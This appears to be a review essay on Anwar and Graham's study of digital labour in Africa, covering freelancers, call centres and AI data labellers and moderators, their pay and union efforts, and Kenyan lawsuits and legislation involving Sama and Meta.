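Kenneth has a diploma in international relations from the University of Nairobi. He started as a call centre agent on about US$200 a month before tax, and was earning about US$318 as a team leader when Anwar and Graham interviewed him in 2016. As an agent he had worked 50 hours a week in split shifts, from 8 a.m. to 1 p.m. and from 6 p.m. to 11 p.m. He was helping to put a younger brother and sister through school. He had a permanent contract, but he believed the company could dismiss him at any time, and he couldn't have afforded a lawyer to fight a dismissal.

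Kenyangi trained as a social worker. She fell ill while working at a consulting firm and left because her boss would not give her three months off. By 2017 she was making about US$500 a week on Upwork, more than ten times Kenneth's starting pay. She had private health insurance and had invested in farming in her home village. She worked mostly between nine at night and five in the morning, and some weeks she had no work.

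Kenyangi was highly unusual, so her case does not show that platforms generally pay ten times as much as call centres. In June 2019, only 54 Ugandan profiles on Upwork had any earnings. Other online workers made very little. Noah earned a dollar for answering fifty questions from the users of a mobile app, which could take him two hours.

Anwar and Graham judge the quality of digital jobs by seven things: income, autonomy, bargaining power, freedom to join a union, inclusion in society and the economy, skills and mobility, and labour agency, which is what workers do to cope with their conditions or change them. They describe how the jobs affect people's lives under four headings. "Freedom" is the ability to earn a living and pursue one's own goals, "flexibility" is control over when, where and how fast one works, "precarity" is insecurity, and "vulnerability" is having no acceptable alternative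 to putting up with bad treatment.

Kenyangi's job gives her a lot of freedom and a fair amount of flexibility, but her income is precarious. Kenneth has a regular wage but almost no flexibility, and he is vulnerable. When he tried to recruit his colleagues to a union, his boss told him to choose between the union and his job. He had won over about 150 people when the company dismissed 70 of them, and he had to start again.

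Anwar and Graham think the same person can feel independent at one time and insecure at another, often for the same reason, so they don't sort jobs into good and bad ones. Kenyangi's short contracts let her choose her clients but also let clients drop her. Pat, in South Africa, won a contract to serve French-speaking customers and lost it overnight because the client didn't want a Belgian accent.

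How much this matters depends on what other work and benefits a person has. Dean, a virtual assistant on Upwork in Johannesburg, also had a regular job at a travel company, with medical cover and a pension, and he wasn't worried about losing the online work. Amahle, a data entry worker also in South Africa, said her irregular hours and pay contributed to stress and depression.

Call centres offer some things that platforms do not. For more than half of the agents in the study, the job was their first in the formal sector, and some firms provided meals and transport. But these jobs are becoming less secure. According to South Africa's industry body, the share of call centre staff with permanent full-time jobs fell from 91.7 per cent in 2015 to about 76 per cent in 2017. Promotions are also scarce, because a call centre needs many agents and few team leaders. Freelancers found that local employers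 didn't recognise their experience on platforms.

The four headings help describe a job, but they don't show how to weigh its good points against its bad ones. Kenyangi did this easily, saying she would turn down a local job at US$10 an hour, partly because she might spend two hours in traffic each way.

### How freelancers push back

Online freelancers rarely strike, but they have other ways of improving their position. Following the geographer Cindi Katz, Anwar and Graham distinguish between "resilience" (getting by without changing one's situation), "reworking" (getting better terms within it) and "resistance" (knowingly opposing it). They call the freelancers' methods "hidden transcripts", the political scientist James Scott's term for what people do out of sight of those with power over them.

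Kenny and Jess, two friends in Ghana, are an example of resilience. Upwork closed Kenny's account for making too many bids without winning any work, so they shared Jess's account and a single computer.

Kelly, a transcriber in Uganda, practised reworking. Her profile asked for US$15 an hour, but she looked up what each client had paid in the past. If the average was US$20, she asked for that, and they might settle on US$18.

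Zain, a designer in Ghana, resisted when a client refused to pay. He had delivered the first part of the job through the file-sharing service Dropbox. He removed the remaining files, and the client quickly paid.

The categories overlap a good deal. Some freelancers connect a second screen so that the screenshots don't show what else they are doing, and Anwar and Graham count this as both reworking and resistance. They treat Kelly's bargaining as reworking, but they class bargaining by Ben, a virtual assistant in Nairobi, as resistance because he cancelled his contract to get a raise. He did this twice with the same Canadian client and gained half a dollar an hour. Debare, in Lagos, got a larger raise, from US$400 to US$550 a month, after telling his client that he would leave.

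Such threats work mainly for people who already have good reviews and a client who trusts them. Newcomers can't risk losing a contract, and a bad review hurts a freelancer much more than it hurts a client. Some of the tactics also make it harder for honest beginners to win a first contract. Isa, in Kenya, used ten accounts so that he could make more bids, and some newcomers paid clients to post fake jobs and give them five stars.

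Call centre agents, who work side by side, have more chance of organising openly. By 2016, the Communications Workers Union of Kenya had signed collective agreements with two outsourcing firms. But temporary contracts make it easy for companies to get rid of organisers. Dave, in Nairobi, was a union representative while his company was discussing a collective agreement. The company waited until his contract ran out and didn't renew it.

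## AI data work in Africa and the proposed remedies

In 2017 Anwar and Graham visited a centre in a rural African town, ten hours' drive from the nearest international airport, where 300 people worked in three eight-hour shifts a day to prepare material for machine-learning systems. Its foreign owner had started there in 2012 with old shipping containers and a satellite connection. The workers matched names to photographs of celebrities they had never heard of, corrected hotel details for travel sites and labelled objects in photographs, usually of American suburbs. A sales team in the United States found the clients.

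The software in driverless cars learns to tell a pavement from a road by processing millions of street images in which a person has already marked both. Workers at the centre also marked wires, leaves, the outlines of door numbers and, in one picture, a bird on top of a pole.

An image took between one and five hours, and the target was seven images per eight-hour shift. That allowed about 69 minutes per image without any breaks, and a single five-hour image would leave half an hour for each of the other six. A worker could meet the target only if nearly every image was of the quickest kind, so unless most images were simple, most workers must have missed it.

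Nobody had told the workers what the labels were for. When Anwar and Graham asked one of them how the pictures were being used, the worker replied, "They don't tell me; they just want lots of tagged images."

### How much of AI is made in Africa

The centre is the book's first example of how today's most advanced digital technologies are all "made in Africa". It is a good example of the labour that Anwar and Graham want readers to notice and that technology companies seldom mention. But "all" goes well beyond their evidence, because only some of the people they interviewed did data work. Interviews also can't show what share of the world's data labels comes from Africa, especially when the workers don't know which products they are working on.

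It would be safer to say that AI is partly made in Africa, because workers elsewhere have done much of the data work. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that was used in 2012 to show how well deep learning could work. More than 50,000 people labelled the pictures through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and a 2018 study found that three quarters of the site's workers were in the United States. Other centres of data work include India, Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela.

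*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to find out where in Africa people do this work. Five of its eight authors are officers of the African Content Moderators Union, whose members check posts for social media companies. The other three work for both PersonalData.IO, a Swiss campaign group, and a university. The union members named companies they knew, and the team then collected details from the companies' websites. Inside knowledge was useful because some firms change their names or describe data work as "call centre services".

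They found 17 firms, which mostly serve North American and European clients. Ten of the firms are active in Africa and together operate in 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the ten are general outsourcing companies, and an office in a given country may be only a call centre. The staff numbers are also hard to believe. Pidoux and colleagues give Africashore 3,047,956 employees, more than Walmart has. The map is useful as a list of firms, but it doesn't overturn Anwar and Graham's finding that digital work is concentrated in a few African countries.

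Tubaro and colleagues compared data work on three continents between 2018 and 2022, using more than 3,600 questionnaires and over 350 interviews. They also watched people work at four companies in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar. Their main cases differ a good deal:

| Country | Usual arrangement | Pay and security |
|---|---|---|
| France | People working alone at home through a platform | Low and irregular; two thirds have another job |
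| Madagascar | Employees of small and medium-sized local firms | Similar to other outsourcing jobs; contracts often short, pay sometimes late |
| Venezuela | People working alone through international platforms | Lowest of the three, such as US$0.50 to US$1.50 for solving 1,000 captchas |

French companies sent work to Madagascar because people there speak French and the island already had call centres. Few Malagasy workers freelance from home, since an internet connection costs too much. Clients who needed secrecy or accuracy preferred firms with permanent offices and sometimes stayed with them for years. Those who mainly wanted volume used online marketplaces. So workers are easier to replace in some kinds of data work than in others, although Graham and Anwar's account of the planetary labour market tends to suggest that they are equally replaceable in all of them.

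Workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar, watched the pictures from "smart" cameras in some French shops and raised the alarm about shoplifters. The job had to be kept secret because the cameras were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically. Tubaro and colleagues call this "AI impersonation", and distinguish it from preparing data for a system and from checking the system's results.

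Graham has also continued to write about AI labour, including in *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a book with James Muldoon and Callum Cant.

### Pay and contracts

Pidoux and colleagues also surveyed 81 data workers reached through the union. All but three were content moderators, nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 83 per cent were out of work. The survey therefore provides little evidence about labellers or people who are satisfied with their jobs. Most respondents had worked for Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing company that describes itself as an "ethical AI company".

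Of the 63 people who answered a question about contracts, 42 had contracts of a year or less and seven had none at all. Fifteen had contracts of under three months, 14 of them at Sama. Some 61 per cent said they worked more than eight hours a day, though only 44 per cent had contracts for days that long.

Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned US$500 a month or less, in a country where average earnings are US$590. The largest group earned between US$251 and US$500. Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, reported similar pay for Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, some of whom earned as little as US$1.50 an hour for watching videos of rape and murder. At that rate, 22 eight-hour days would bring in US$264, which is also close to what Kenyan call centres were paying when Anwar and Graham did their research.

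The companies reject much of the criticism. Sama has called the allegations against it "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to TIME. Meta has said that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama can also point out that all nine of the survey's respondents who earned more than US$500 had worked there. But this does little to address the workers' other main complaints, which were emotional stress and fear of reprisals.

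### Whether AI is replacing the workers

AI systems can now transcribe recordings, write web pages and identify objects in photographs, tasks that many of the people in *The Digital Continent* did for a living. Data workers have helped make this possible. A content moderator's decision to remove or keep a post, for example, can be used to train software to make the same kind of decision.

The number of Africans who have lost work as a result is much harder to establish. Tubaro and colleagues leave open whether automation will destroy jobs, and they finished their fieldwork in 2022, before the current language models appeared. Pidoux and colleagues did not measure job losses from automation either. The high unemployment among their respondents could come from dismissals, expired contracts or the way the union found them. The shoplifting cameras give some reason for caution about claims of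 automation, because their supposed AI was creating jobs in Madagascar. Still, a transcriber such as Kenyangi is in a much weaker position than she was in 2017, since a client who once compared her price with those of workers in Manila can now compare it with the price of machine transcription.

### Regulating the buyers

Most of the demand for platform work comes from the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia, and Anwar and Graham want those countries to regulate the companies that buy the work. A client can escape a Kenyan law by moving the job to Manila, but a law in the client's country would cover both places. Their model is Germany's supply chain law, which holds German companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers abroad. It was still a proposal when they wrote, and parliament passed it in 2021. Anwar and Graham suggest a similar "Cloudwork Act" to guarantee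 minimum pay to remote workers, whatever their country or employment status.

Tubaro and colleagues recommend much the same thing, modelled on a French law. They argue that turning platform workers into employees won't be enough, because Malagasy data workers already have employment contracts and their work is still insecure. Their employers are small firms with little money, and the technology companies that profit most from the work have no obligations to them.

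Such a law would be difficult to enforce. One French worker checked whether an American company's voice assistant had understood its users. The company had hired a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website. A Spanish subcontractor recruited the worker, and an Italian one managed the work day to day. A regulator would have to trace the job through these four intermediaries before it could hold the American company responsible.

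The level of the minimum matters too. Anwar and Graham mention a proposal for a global minimum wage set at half of each country's median wage. Half of Kenya's average earnings is US$295 a month, and half the median would probably be less. Most of the people in Pidoux and colleagues' survey already earned about that much or more, yet 89 per cent of those who were asked about problems complained of low pay. The proposal would do more for freelancers earning a dollar an hour than for moderators in Nairobi.

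### Scores, cooperatives and unions

Public pressure can work without a new law. In 2015 Human Rights Watch reported on abuses in Cambodia's garment factories, and the clothing company H&M said it would try to end the use of short-term contracts there. Fairwork, the project Graham directs, applies similar pressure to labour platforms. It scores the large ones out of ten, whether or not they agree to it, and publishes the results. A platform can get two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, one for meeting a basic standard and another for meeting a stricter one.

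A bad score harms a company only if its clients, its workers or the public care about it. Anwar and Graham accept that scores can't replace regulation or stronger unions, and they disclose Graham's role.

Fairwork has also examined Sama, where it found "a broader culture of fear". According to Pidoux and colleagues, Sama's managers discussed the findings and promised improvements, but continuing lawsuits and protests suggest that the problems remain. They may be right, but many of the people they surveyed had left their jobs and may have been describing conditions before any changes.

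Anwar and Graham are more sceptical of "impact sourcing", in which companies deliberately hire disadvantaged people. Sama, then called Samasource, was one of the firms that adopted it. In a country with very high unemployment, almost any recruit counts as disadvantaged, so a company can hire cheaply and present this as a good deed.

In 2019 they also briefly mentioned platform cooperatives, which are platforms owned by their workers, but the book's last chapter doesn't take up the idea. A cooperative would give workers a say over fees and ratings, but it would still have to win clients from Upwork.

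They put most of their hope in unions that work together across borders. Their example is the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company, which had only American and Canadian members when they wrote but might one day include the Africans who label Google's images. They also argue that workers can put pressure on a global company from a single place. In 2018, for instance, a nine-day strike by Kenyan drivers got Uber and its rival Taxify to raise fares slightly. But Uber couldn't replace those drivers with people in Manila, so the strike is a poor guide to what image labellers could achieve.

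### Kenya's courts and parliament

Kenyan data workers have had more success in court. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* that Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions in May 2022, and that another 43 moderators later brought their own case. Motaung alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. According to TIME, if the moderators win, technology companies could be liable in Kenya for what happens at their subcontractors. That would give Kenyan workers much of what Anwar and Graham hoped to get from laws in richer countries.

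Meta and Sama lost an appeal in September 2024, but the central question is still open. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (November 2026), Ngugi described the dispute as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. By then, workers on three-month contracts had been waiting four and a half years for an answer.

Kenya's data workers have also organised. The African Content Moderators Union has supported the legal cases, and labellers have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association. The five union officers who helped make the map all lost their jobs at Sama or at Majorel, another outsourcing company, and regard this as retaliation. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements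 at their workplace. The ruling is a gain, but it wouldn't have protected Dave, the union representative whose employer let his contract run out.

The Kenyan government has mostly taken the industry's side. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a town hall meeting that Sama had come to him about the lawsuits and that he had changed the law, so that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". But in 2025 technology workers challenged the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 in the High Court, saying it resulted from lobbying by Meta and Sama, according to Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*.

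allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in July 2026 members of parliament were considering a change to the Employment Act that would recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees. How much this would help workers depends largely on whom the law treats as the employer. If it is only the outsourcing firm, a moderator could sue Sama and still have no claim against Meta.

A broader law on AI is further off. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected Kenya's AI Bill in October 2026 because it feared that heavy penalties would hold back local companies.

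### Whether strict rules drive jobs away

Ruto also said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because Kenyans were "giving them trouble", according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. His warning seemed to come true in April 2026. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta ended a large data annotation contract with Sama, which announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi.

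The cuts are better evidence of how much Nairobi depends on a few American clients than of lawsuits driving work away. Sama said only that client programmes change, and Meta could have left over price, quality or automation. It is also unclear whether the work left Kenya. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* mentions reports that Majorel would replace Sama, though these may refer to an earlier time when Majorel took over moderation work from Sama.

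Anwar and Graham themselves ask what local regulation can do when jobs can move so easily. They answer that African governments should enforce minimum standards anyway and compete on skills, because some country will always offer lower wages. They point out that India and the Philippines still attract a lot of digital work even though their wages have risen.

This argument is persuasive about wages but less so about lawsuits, because a company can plan for a gradual rise in pay more easily than for a court judgment of unknown size. One of the skills they recommend has also dated badly. They wrote that Kenya's speciality was copywriting, which is among the easiest jobs to give to a language model.

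Their case for regulating the buyers is stronger, and some of the workers have made it too. When Ruto visited the United States, nearly a hundred African technology workers signed an open letter to President Biden, coordinated by the British campaign group Foxglove. As Foxglove's *We need jobs* explains, they wanted a planned trade deal with Kenya to oblige American technology companies to obey international law. A company could not escape this duty by moving the work from Sama to another firm in Nairobi, but it could by moving the work to Uganda, unless the United States imposed the same duty there.
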